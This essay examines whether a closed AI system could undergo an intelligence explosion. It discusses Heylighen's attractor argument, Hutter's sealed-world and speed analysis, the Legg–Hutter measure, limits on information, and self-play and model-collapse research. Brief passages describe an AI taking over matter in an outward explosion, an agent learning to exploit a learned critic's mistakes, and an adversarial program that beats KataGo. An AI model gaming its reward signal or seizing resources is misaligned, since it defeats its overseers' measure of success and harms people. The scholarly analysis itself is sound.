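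But a computer can go through an enormous number of states before it repeats one. A counter with N bits that adds 1 at every step goes through all 2^N states first. With 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary laptop has more than a hundred billion bits. The stars would burn out long before a laptop had to repeat a state, so the theorem puts no useful limit on what a computer can achieve in the meantime.

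Heylighen also drew on Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who studied networks of simulated light bulbs that switch on or off depending on other bulbs. These networks always settle into a repeating cycle, but Kauffman's *At Home in the Universe* (1995) describes how much the cycle's length depends on the wiring. He expected a network of 1,000 bulbs to have a cycle of about 30 states if each bulb responds to two others. If each of the 1,000 bulbs responds to all the others, the typical cycle has about 10^150 states. Neither network gets any input, but only the first would start repeating within a practical amount of time.

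A system that settles down need not settle into a poor state. Ashby, whom Heylighen cited in support, thought that settling down explained how adaptation comes about. *Principle of Self-Organization*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work that Heylighen and Turchin edited, quotes Ashby's claim that every isolated system with fixed laws "will develop organisms that are adapted to their environments". He reasoned that most of a system's states are unstable, so moving to a stable one is a kind of selection that eliminates many states and keeps a few. Ashby's "organisms" can be very simple, since anything that persists qualifies. Even so, his argument places adapted things at the attractor, and it gives no reason to expect them to be less intelligent than people.

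### Energy and information

The chemist Ilya Prigogine, Heylighen's third theoretical source, studied how order arises in systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his 1977 award contrasts crystals, which can last in isolation, with what Prigogine called dissipative structures, which need a constant supply of energy. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below begins to circulate in a regular pattern of hexagonal cells, and the pattern disappears when the heating stops. A reader might infer that a closed AI would run down in the same way.

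But an AI cut off from new data is not isolated in the physicist's sense. It draws electricity and gives off heat, so it is open to energy though closed to information. In the hexagon example, the stove supplies heat but no description of a hexagon, and the pattern comes from the way the liquid moves. Prigogine's work therefore shows that a system can become more ordered when it receives energy but no instructions. It does not show that the order will keep increasing, since under steady heating the cells can form and then stay as they are.

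The Earth is another, larger example. It receives sunlight and radiates heat, but almost no information about how to build an organism arrives from space. Life has still become far more complex over billions of years. Heylighen could reply that every organism has an environment outside itself, made up of other organisms, changing climates and drifting continents. That is true, but all of these are part of the Earth. If variety within a system is enough to sustain this growth in complexity, a large simulation could in principle provide it for its inhabitants too, and the remaining question is how large the simulation would have to be.

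### The record of artificial life

Heylighen's empirical support came from artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate evolution and other lifelike processes. He noted that complexity in these simulations grows for a while and then stagnates, which is still the usual result. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) states that most artificial evolutionary systems show an initial burst of adaptation before the population settles on a locally good solution and produces little that is new. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) likewise reports that most artificial systems fall short of the unbounded innovation found in biology.

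There are now exceptions, though. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review a family of very simple models in which patterns compete for room to copy themselves. A hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any data into an arbitrary-looking number, gives each pattern a score. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score replaces the other, with occasional mutations. There are vastly more possible large patterns than small ones, so there is nearly always a larger pattern with a better score left to find.

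The models produced very different results. In the first, growth was limited, partly because crowding among the particles made the simulation extremely slow. A version without space showed continuous adaptation and unbounded growth in the size of the patterns, but little diversity. A version on a grid did not adapt or grow meaningfully. The next grid version, which treated each connected group of cells as an individual, achieved adaptation, growth and diversity together. None of these worlds received outside data once it was running, so the rules, rather than a lack of input, explain why one grid version stagnated and the other did not.

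Horiguchi and Sayama made further changes to the rules of the successful version, running each setting 30 times for 2,000 steps on a 100-by-100-cell grid. Patterns grew larger when they could compete only with others nearby. They became more varied when the score sometimes depended on both competitors together, though too much of this limited growth. In much larger worlds, some runs shifted to a different regime in which size dominated completely. This happened partly because the program picks competitors by choosing cells at random, so a large pattern gets more chances to copy itself and becomes larger still.

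*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a simulation with a similar tipping point. Technology stays simple under some settings, while under others its complexity accelerates past the simulation's limit of 10,000. Growth depends on random changes that keep opening up possibilities and on enough resources to exploit them. At low complexity, scarce resources can mask the advantages of expanding, so a system that seems stuck may just be below the threshold.

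These models refute the claim that every closed simulation stagnates in practice, but they are weak evidence that a closed system could become more intelligent. A pattern with a high hash score cannot do anything useful, and a pattern does not become more intelligent just by growing. Some kinds of complexity are easy to produce. Dorin and McCormack (2002), in *Self-Assembling Dynamical Hierarchies*, presented a simulated hierarchy with infinitely many levels and themselves called it trivial. Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution. *TerraLingua* (2026) identifies one reason for this. Most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of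 novelty nobody thought to measure.

So Heylighen is still right that nobody has seen simulated evolution go from simple replicators to anything like an animal's intelligence. But that is weaker than the claim he needs, because the simulations may have failed only because their worlds were small and their rules badly chosen. Their failure is also little evidence about a machine that already designs software as well as people do, since such a machine could work out which changes were worth trying, whereas evolution in these models tries changes blindly.

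### How high the ceiling is

Heylighen conceded that the early gains might carry a system to AI+, or even AI++, before improvement levelled off. This concession matters more than any of the examples above, because a process that reached AI++ and then stopped would still be an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase on some measure of intelligence and that each generation gains 10%. The system would reach AI++ in 49 generations, and Chalmers's conclusion would be unaffected if the fiftieth gained nothing.

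The attractor argument therefore rules out endless improvement in a finite closed system, but an intelligence explosion does not need improvement to be endless. To rule out an explosion, Heylighen would have to show that improvement stops before AI++. His only figures for AI-like self-improvement concern the speed of a program that cannot change what it computes. Something else would have to stop improvement that early, such as the machine running out of things to learn from its own data.

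## Speed and intelligence in a sealed virtual world

Heylighen's closed system received nothing from outside. The people running a sealed virtual world, however, could give it a faster computer without letting in any information. Hutter asked what its inhabitants would gain, and his answer depends on what the extra computing power speeds up. In one case, everyone inside would live a thousand times faster but be no more intelligent.

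He imagined a world like Second Life, an online platform where people control simulated characters, but inhabited by human minds copied into software. They would cooperate, compete for resources and be intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors. Unlike Heylighen, he accepted that intelligence could exist in such a world, because he assumed that a computer can simulate everything in nature, including minds. But he doubted that anyone, inside or outside, would be able to tell that intelligence there had exploded.

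### Where the computing power goes

If the computer never got any bigger, its inhabitants could still copy objects and one another easily and breed better programs by artificial evolution. But they could not build a faster computer, because every virtual machine would run on the same real one. Hutter expected such a society to keep producing inventions, fashions and art, and perhaps to go through sudden upheavals or collapses. He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible there, even if the inhabitants improved their algorithms.

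Hutter gave no separate argument for this, and it is the weakest part of his case. Human history offers some support, since people's brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years while their knowledge has grown enormously. But software minds, unlike people, could rewrite themselves. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It adds that a machine with limited hardware might think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. To rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, Hutter would have to show that software improvements run out before they produce a quality superintelligence.

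An inhabitant's share of computing power can also grow while the total stays fixed. Hutter expected the inhabitants to compete for computing power. If a million inhabitants started with equal shares and one ended up with everything, it would have a million times its original share without any new hardware.

If the owners add hardware that speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, nobody inside would notice, because clocks, rivers and thoughts would all run faster by the same factor. With a 1,000-fold speed-up, ten virtual years would take about 3.7 days. An inhabitant who would have spent a virtual month choosing a career would still spend a month on it and make the same choice. Only a window onto the real world would reveal the change, since the people outside would seem to move a thousand times more slowly. Hutter noted that they would look slower but not dumber. If the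 speed rose towards infinity as a fixed date approached, the inhabitants could live through an endless future before that date, while the world outside would seem to stop.

The owners could instead use the new hardware to add inhabitants. Each individual would have the same computing power as before, so Hutter concluded that each one's intelligence would stay bounded, even with better algorithms. The society would produce more inventions per year and might become more intelligent as a whole, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he did not think this would necessarily continue as the society grew, since he saw no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent when more individuals take part.

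The remaining possibilities speed up only the agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, or only its environment. If only the agent runs 1,000 times faster, it has 1,000 times as long to think about everything it observes. Its decisions should improve, but new information arrives slowly, and a one-day experiment feels like a 2.7-year wait. If only the environment runs 1,000 times faster, the result of a year-long experiment arrives after less than nine hours of the agent's time. The agent is then better informed but has less time to think about each piece of information. Hutter compared this to working with slow colleagues who suddenly speed up.

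| Use of computing power | Effect on an individual | Intelligence explosion, according to Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays fixed | Better software, but no faster computer to run it on | Implausible |
| Speeds up inhabitants and surroundings equally | Same decisions, and nothing seems to change | None that the inhabitants could notice |
| Adds inhabitants | Intelligence stays bounded | Not for individuals, but possible for the society as a whole |
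| Speeds up the agent alone | More thought about each observation | Better decisions, perhaps up to a limit set by scarce information |
| Speeds up the environment alone | More information for each decision, but less thought | Better decisions, up to a limit on how much the agent can process |

From the agent's point of view, speeding up its environment is the same as slowing down the agent. The quality of its decisions therefore depends on how much it can think between one event and the next, which doesn't change if the agent and environment speed up by the same factor.

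### The view from outside

People outside would see the virtual world speed up. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would soon fall behind. After one day of recording a world that ran 1,000 times faster than they could follow, they would have almost three years of events to watch. Eventually their equipment would not keep up either, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, such as how much heat the computer gave off. Hutter doubted that anyone would still connect these measurements with intelligence. The inhabitants could slow down to talk to people, but a human brain could still take in only a limited amount.

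He supported this with an argument from information theory. A society short of memory has good reason to compress its information. Compression removes regularities, and once none are left, the result is indistinguishable from random noise. He also pointed out that a library of every possible book contains no information, so a society that produced enough text might end up with less to say. He suggested that an increasingly intelligent society might therefore look more and more like noise from outside.

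The library comparison is unconvincing, because an intelligent society would write only the few books worth writing, not every possible one. The compression argument is better, but it concerns how the society stores its information. A compressed film file also looks like noise, yet it plays normally with the right software. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives Hutter more support. It treats the structure an observer can find in data as dependent on the observer's computing power, and suggests that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data. Human observers might then see only randomness where the inhabitants saw order.

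Even so, people can recognise intelligence they cannot follow. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can see that a program has beaten the world champion. Outsiders could give the virtual society problems and check whether its answers worked, although this would make the world less sealed.

All this concerns what Hutter called an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. In an outward explosion, the computer would take over more and more matter, and people would have to compete with it for resources. He thought they could probably only flee, and eventually could not even do that. Chalmers agreed that outsiders would probably not observe the whole process, but he was more inclined than Hutter to think they would notice an explosion. He thought an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and an outward one might involve a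 brief period of contact with people or their sudden death.

Robin Hanson, who also contributed to the symposium, objected in his blog post *Hutter on Singularity* to the idea that understanding would break off at some point. He compared Hutter's virtual society to earlier societies that changed faster than their neighbours. Foragers found farmers harder to understand as farming societies changed faster, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but neither group reached a sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. Hanson added that farmers quickly displaced foragers because they wanted land, while industry has left most farming in place, so a new economy that did not depend on land might leave the old ones alone for a long time. The comparison is reassuring about the early stages, but every society in it consisted of people with similar brains who thought at the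 same speed.

Hutter asked in what sense intelligence has exploded if the inhabitants feel no change and outsiders see only noise. He compared this to asking whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. An explosion that nobody noticed could still have happened, but saying so requires a definition of intelligence that does not depend on anyone's impressions.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

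Hutter already had such a definition. He and Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and so on. In chess, for example, the observation could be the position on the board, the action a move and the reward a number that is higher for a win. The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then:

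Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The symbols mean:

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action (or the probability of each action) from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1.
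- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is best. An agent scores well if it expects simple patterns and uses them.

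Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this scale because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a probability according to its weight. It updates these probabilities as observations come in, considers all possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and checking all those futures would be infeasible anyway. But its score is still the maximum of Υ, and Hutter pointed out that, at face value, the existence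 of a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

The maximum is much less of an obstacle than it sounds. Suppose the shortest description of our world takes 1,000 bits, which is probably far too few. Going from complete failure to complete success in our world would then add at most about 10^−301 to an agent's score. The agent would presumably also do better in many simpler environments, but it could still gain enormous power over our world with a negligible change in its total score. Hutter made a similar point about competition, that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide who survived or who transformed the universe.

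A more basic problem with the scale is that an agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence depends entirely on the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so changing the machine changes which environments carry the most weight. With an unlucky choice, AIXI itself can behave very badly. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective, though they allowed that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

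Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, cannot be used to determine whether intelligence has an objective ceiling. Υ has a maximum for every choice of reference machine, but this follows from capping the rewards and giving each environment a limited weight, so we can learn little about minds from it.

### How a simple world limits intelligence

Hutter illustrated the idea of a ceiling with two toy worlds. In one, the inhabitants do nothing but play tic-tac-toe. They can work out a perfect strategy by playing against themselves. Once they have, making them a million times faster would give them more games per second but no better moves. An AI++ could live in this world, but its intelligence would give it no advantage over a child who had learned the strategy.

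In the other world the inhabitants play only chess. Chess also has a perfect strategy, since a player could in principle examine every possible continuation to the end of the game and work back to the best move. But this takes so much computation that players can keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess therefore leaves far more room for improvement than tic-tac-toe, though the room is still limited.

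Whether improvement in the chess world looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If perfect play counts as an intelligence I of 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t until t reaches 1, then progress is steady and stops at 1. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1−I), a program with I = 0.9 scores 10 and one with I = 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter called this a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion. He found the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

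The new scale is less artificial than he suggested. If I is the chance of getting a task right, then 1/(1−I) is the average number of tasks up to and including the first mistake. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters a great deal to anyone who needs a machine to finish a job with thousands of steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same example. A system's average time between failures can go to infinity on a certain date, even though the only thing that happens then is that its reliability reaches 100%. He calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that appears or disappears depending on how people measure. He also notes that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo, the standard chess rating system, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

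A different scale for measuring intelligence cannot create room for improvement, though. Nobody in the tic-tac-toe world can do anything cleverer than avoid losing. Even perfect play does not guarantee success, since some games favor one player. In Connect Four, for example, a perfect player who moves second still loses to a perfect opponent.

Chalmers had suggested a virtual world with a simple physics. If that world were as simple as tic-tac-toe, its inhabitants would soon have no use for more intelligence, and researchers would learn little by watching them. But simple rules can produce a complex world. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have written many books about how to play it well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports the same pattern in game strategies and chaotic physical systems, where an observer with limited computing power needs a description longer than the underlying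 rules to predict the system well.

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) offers some experimental evidence on how rich a world has to be. The researchers trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Each model was trained on the output of a different rule, then tested on reasoning tasks and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better, while uniform, repetitive and, in many cases, highly chaotic patterns gave worse results. This suggests that a useful world has to be complex but still partly predictable. It does not show that a cellular automaton could take a model beyond the human level, which is much harder than outperforming other small models.

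Other inhabitants can also enrich a world. When they compete for something they all want, such as computing power, each has to predict what the others will do, and this gets harder as the others become more intelligent. Even in a world with simple physics, greater intelligence might therefore remain useful long after the inhabitants had worked out the physics. This doesn't apply to every kind of competition, since a cleverer opponent makes no difference to a perfect tic-tac-toe player.

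### What Hutter expected

This kind of competition is central to Hutter's own forecast. He expected the members of a virtual society to use up whatever computing power it had. Those who wanted more and were good at getting it would spread, while the others would die out. He thought this pressure would breed increasingly intelligent agents, as long as the computing power available to each kept growing. The end point could be a society of agents as close to AIXI as their computing power allowed.

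He argued that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, and that people inside and outside might not recognise an intelligence explosion if it happened. He did not argue that a sealed world rules one out. The case he called implausible has fixed computing power, whereas in the default scenario he expected, the virtual world's computing power grows towards infinity because its inhabitants design better computers and real factories build them. That world receives new hardware from outside, even if its inhabitants never leave the simulation. He also wrote that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, so Chalmers had good reason to count him as a supporter.

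He was less sure how much more intelligent than people a mind could be. He saw no good reason to think that humans are near the top of the scale, and pointed out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he wondered whether people might already be nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he wrote. If people were, the inhabitants of an accelerated world would differ from them only in speed and information, and outsiders could understand a slow-motion recording of the inhabitants for as long as it was possible to make one.

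### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers accepted that the inhabitants of a world might not notice a perfectly uniform speed-up, but doubted that a speed-up would be uniform. Some processes in the world would probably not have accelerated, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with these. In a sealed virtual world, whether the speed-up is uniform depends on how the owners built the world. They could in principle speed up everything together, but inhabitants who could get more computing power for their own minds would have no reason to give an equal share to their surroundings.

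He also expected better algorithms to produce differences in quality that people would notice even during a speed explosion. This directly answers the uniform case. If each generation thinks better as well as faster, its members will solve problems that their parents could not, and they can see this from their own records.

Chalmers's third reply was to McDermott, who doubted that intelligence far above the human level was possible, but it also applies to Hutter. Chalmers judged that even if human thinking is already close to the best possible algorithm, a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years would be many levels beyond people. If the gap were not as large as the one between a human and a mouse, he thought, it would be at least as large as the one between a human and a dog. Since he defined AI++ by the mouse comparison,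 he was claiming that speed and numbers alone could get very close to AI++.

Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to do everything about 158 million times faster than the real project did. Much of the real project was building plants and waiting for experiments, which faster thinking would not speed up nearly that much. The example works better for a purely intellectual project, such as developing a branch of mathematics. A being that could do five years of a large department's mathematics in a second would be extraordinary, even if a human mathematician could have done each step.

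### Whether the line between speed and intelligence holds

The usual argument for distinguishing speed from intelligence uses the example of a dog. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh adapts an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge: "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess." More time to think will not help a mind that lacks the right way of thinking. Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which thinking faster may not replace.

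But speed does more for a person than for a dog, because a person can write down intermediate results, check them and look for a better method. With enough time and paper, a patient beginner could search every possible line of play in chess and find a perfect move. At ordinary speed this would take longer than the age of the universe, so the beginner needs speed rather than insight. In the tic-tac-toe world, by contrast, the players already know everything worth knowing, so extra speed is useless to them.

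Hutter drew a similar distinction between algorithms. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever someone stops them and a better one if they have run longer. Some of them eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, but on complicated problems, especially those that involve learning, they usually level off below it. More speed therefore improves a program's decisions only until it levels off, and further improvement requires finding a better algorithm.

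He also asked whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives exactly the same answers more slowly. In chess, for example, a technique called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result of a search, so a program that uses it chooses moves as good as those from a full search to the same depth, but much sooner. The two programs play equally well without a clock, but under a time limit the faster one can search further ahead, so it no longer gives the same answers as the slower one, and it wins.

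The Legg–Hutter measure separates speed from intelligence because its environments wait for the agent to act. An agent that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that takes a second. *Universal Intelligence* defends leaving efficiency out by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for brain size but less convincing for time, because rivals and predators do not wait and exams have time limits. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that a superintelligence, by definition, has to beat people at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. The Legg–Hutter measure does count a different kind of quickness, learning from few observations.

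The distinction between speed and intelligence holds as long as the world speeds up along with the agent or pauses until it acts. It breaks down when an agent gets more time to think before it must answer, because much of what people call intelligence is finding the answer in time. Chalmers accepted that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, which he thought people could do reasonably well, and then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence. Even this separation has awkward cases, such as alpha-beta pruning, a better algorithm whose whole benefit is speed.

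A uniform 1,000-fold speed-up would give people outside the virtual world a thousand years of its society's mathematics in one year, even if no inhabitant was cleverer than the cleverest person alive today. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, though the term matters less to people outside than the results they receive each year. He regards such growth as a lower bound on what could happen, because the machines could also use some of that labour to become more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at everything, because their progress has relied heavily on training on problems whose answers a program can check, and many problems aren't like that.

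## What computation can add without new data

A program can learn without new outside data by training on problems whose answers it can check. The strongest closed-world claim is that this learning would stop long before AI++. Computation only rearranges what is already in the machine, the argument goes, so a machine that receives nothing new would soon learn everything it ever could. This claim is the strongest because two theorems appear to prove it. Both theorems are true, but neither accounts for the time it takes to work something out.

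### Two limits on information

The first theorem is the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data that a system has about W, and Y anything the system computes from X without observing W again. Then:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses three coins and tells a computer how the first two landed. Before the message, eight results were equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The message leaves two possible results, which is 1 bit, so it carries 2 bits about the coins. However long the computer analyzes the message, it will have only an even chance of guessing the third coin correctly.

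The second theorem concerns algorithmic information. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, the same K that Legg and Hutter used for the complexity of an environment. For any program f that turns x into f(x):

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The inequality holds because a description of x together with a description of f describes the output. The constant c covers the few instructions needed to run f on x. For example, suppose x is 1,000,000 and f prints the first x digits of pi. The output would fill a book, but its K is tiny because a short program can produce it. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die would almost certainly have a K of more than three million bits.

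The second limit seems to severely restrict a machine that improves itself. If the machine is deterministic and gets no input, its starting state, its rule and the number of rounds determine its state at any later time. Writing down a number up to a trillion takes about 40 bits. After a trillion rounds of self-improvement, the machine would therefore contain only about 40 bits more algorithmic information than at the start, the equivalent of five letters of text, even if it had become AI++.

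### Information that is present but out of reach

Chess shows the problem with using Kolmogorov complexity (K) to measure knowledge. A short program could find perfect play by exhaustive search, so a complete table of best moves has a very small K. By this measure, a beginner who has just read the rules already has nearly everything there is to know about chess. But the beginner still loses to experienced players, because nobody could run the search to the end.

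The data processing inequality limits chess even less. Mutual information measures only uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently. The rules of chess fix the best move in a position, so its entropy is zero and the inequality places no limit on finding it. The same is true of mathematics. A short program could list every possible formal proof in order of length and stop at the first one that settles a given theorem. If a proof exists, its Kolmogorov complexity K is no more than the length of that program, however many pages the proof takes up, so by this measure mathematicians since Euclid have added almost no information to their axioms.

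*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, replaces both measures with ones that depend on how much computing an observer can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers every program that can predict some data X within a time limit T. For each program it adds the program's own length to the number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict, and then it picks the program P* with the smallest expected total:

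S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

The length of that program, S_T, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can find in the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that looks random to the observer.

Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the classical entropy of the string is still 256 bits, but its entropy for any observer with realistic computing limits is close to a million bits. This is proven, assuming such generators exist. However, all the new information is noise, and the string's epiplexity stays close to zero.

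The theorem about structure is much weaker. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. (Multiplying two large primes is probably an example.) Under that assumption, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which the paper calls a very modest amount. So the case that computation creates useful information depends on experiments.

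In one experiment, language models were trained to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 updates under a fixed rule. There are only 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. The models quickly learned everything learnable about rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30, however long they trained. On rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of compute to run, so whether a computation produces anything worth learning depends on the particular rule.

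A second experiment used real chess games. One group of models read the moves and then the final position, and another read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task is harder, and with enough computing power, the models that did it learned more structure from the same games. With little computing power, there was no difference.

Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any other task. No amount of computation will let a sealed machine work out how the third coin landed, because none of its information depends on the result. Within these limits, a closed system can discover anything that follows from what it has, if it can find a practical way to do so.

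### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, is still the clearest example of a system improving through computation without new data. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings. To choose a move, AlphaZero searched ahead, using the network to judge which lines of play looked promising. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. Searching ahead finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search, and a better network then improves the next search. The rules, rather than the network's own judgment, determine who wins, which keeps the network's errors from reinforcing themselves.

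After nine hours of training, in which it played about 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Starting from a page of rules, it had learned megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. This refutes the claim that a system without outside data must stop below the human level, at least in games. In Hutter's chess world, it is possible to play much better than the best humans.

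What made this possible was more than time. In a position paper, Tom Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, proposes three conditions for an agent in a closed system to keep improving:

1. Feedback. The agent gets a signal about how well it is doing, and the signal agrees with what an outside observer would count as doing well.
2. Coverage. The agent's experience keeps including everything the observer cares about.
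3. Scale. The agent has enough memory and computing power.

The observer matters because a closed system gets no feedback from the observer and must rely on an internal substitute, such as a score or a learned critic. An agent can use accurate feedback to correct its behaviour, but it can't use that feedback to correct errors in the feedback itself.

Self-play can miss important positions even when every game is scored perfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that had become superhuman mainly through self-play. The new program was weak at ordinary Go but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, often by building a kind of encircled group that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. Such positions had seldom come up in the millions of games KataGo had played against itself. The attacking program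 also learned by playing, without human games, so the researchers found this weakness through more computation of a different kind.

Schaul is most interested in agents whose inputs and outputs are both language, so that they can learn from what they write. He thinks they could get far beyond their initial knowledge, but judged that no training method of the time gave them good enough feedback. Training an agent to predict the next word cannot take it beyond the existing text. Human ratings come from outside the system, so a system that uses them is not closed. A critic trained to imitate human ratings can run inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

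Programming offers a way round this. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes its own training problems and then solves them, and a code executor, which simply runs programs, decides what is correct. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1. It can then set itself three kinds of task:

- Deduction: work out what the program returns for the input 3.
- Abduction: find an input for which the program returns 7.
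- Induction: write a program that turns 3 into 7 and 5 into 11.

The executor also rejects a proposed program if it fails to run, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs. The model gets no reward for setting problems that it always or never solves, which pushes it to set problems that it solves only some of the time. The model got better at mathematics as well as programming. The "zero" in the title means that people wrote none of the training problems, but the model had already learned Python and English from human text.

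*R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), shows how such training can fail. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions and another answered them. The system treated the most common answer among many attempts as correct, rather than checking answers with a program. This worked at first, but as the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. The second copy was therefore learning from a growing share of mistakes, and after several rounds its performance fell. Neither more computing power nor a cleverer way of writing questions fixes a plateau caused by bad feedback.

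### When models train on their own output

Without any check, models can get worse instead of reaching a plateau. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text written by the previous one. Quality fell from one generation to the next. Rare material disappeared first, and the later models wrote repetitive nonsense.

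Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text. The first model learns word frequencies from a 1,000-word sample of that text, and each later model learns them from a 1,000-word sample of the previous model's output. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample. If it does not appear, the first model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later model will use it. Other words become too common by chance, and the errors accumulate.

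The data processing inequality applies here in full. What people write could have been different, so it is a fact about the world, like the third coin. Each generation gets information about that writing only from the previous one, so it can't recover anything that earlier generations lost, and it may lose more.

The remedy for model collapse is to keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive generations of models in two ways, either replacing the old data with the previous model's output or adding that output to the old data. In a simple regression problem, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation, because the errors contributed by successive generations shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so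 on. Language models that kept the original data also avoided collapse. But later generations in the regression problem are never better than the first, so accumulating data keeps the error bounded without producing self-improvement.

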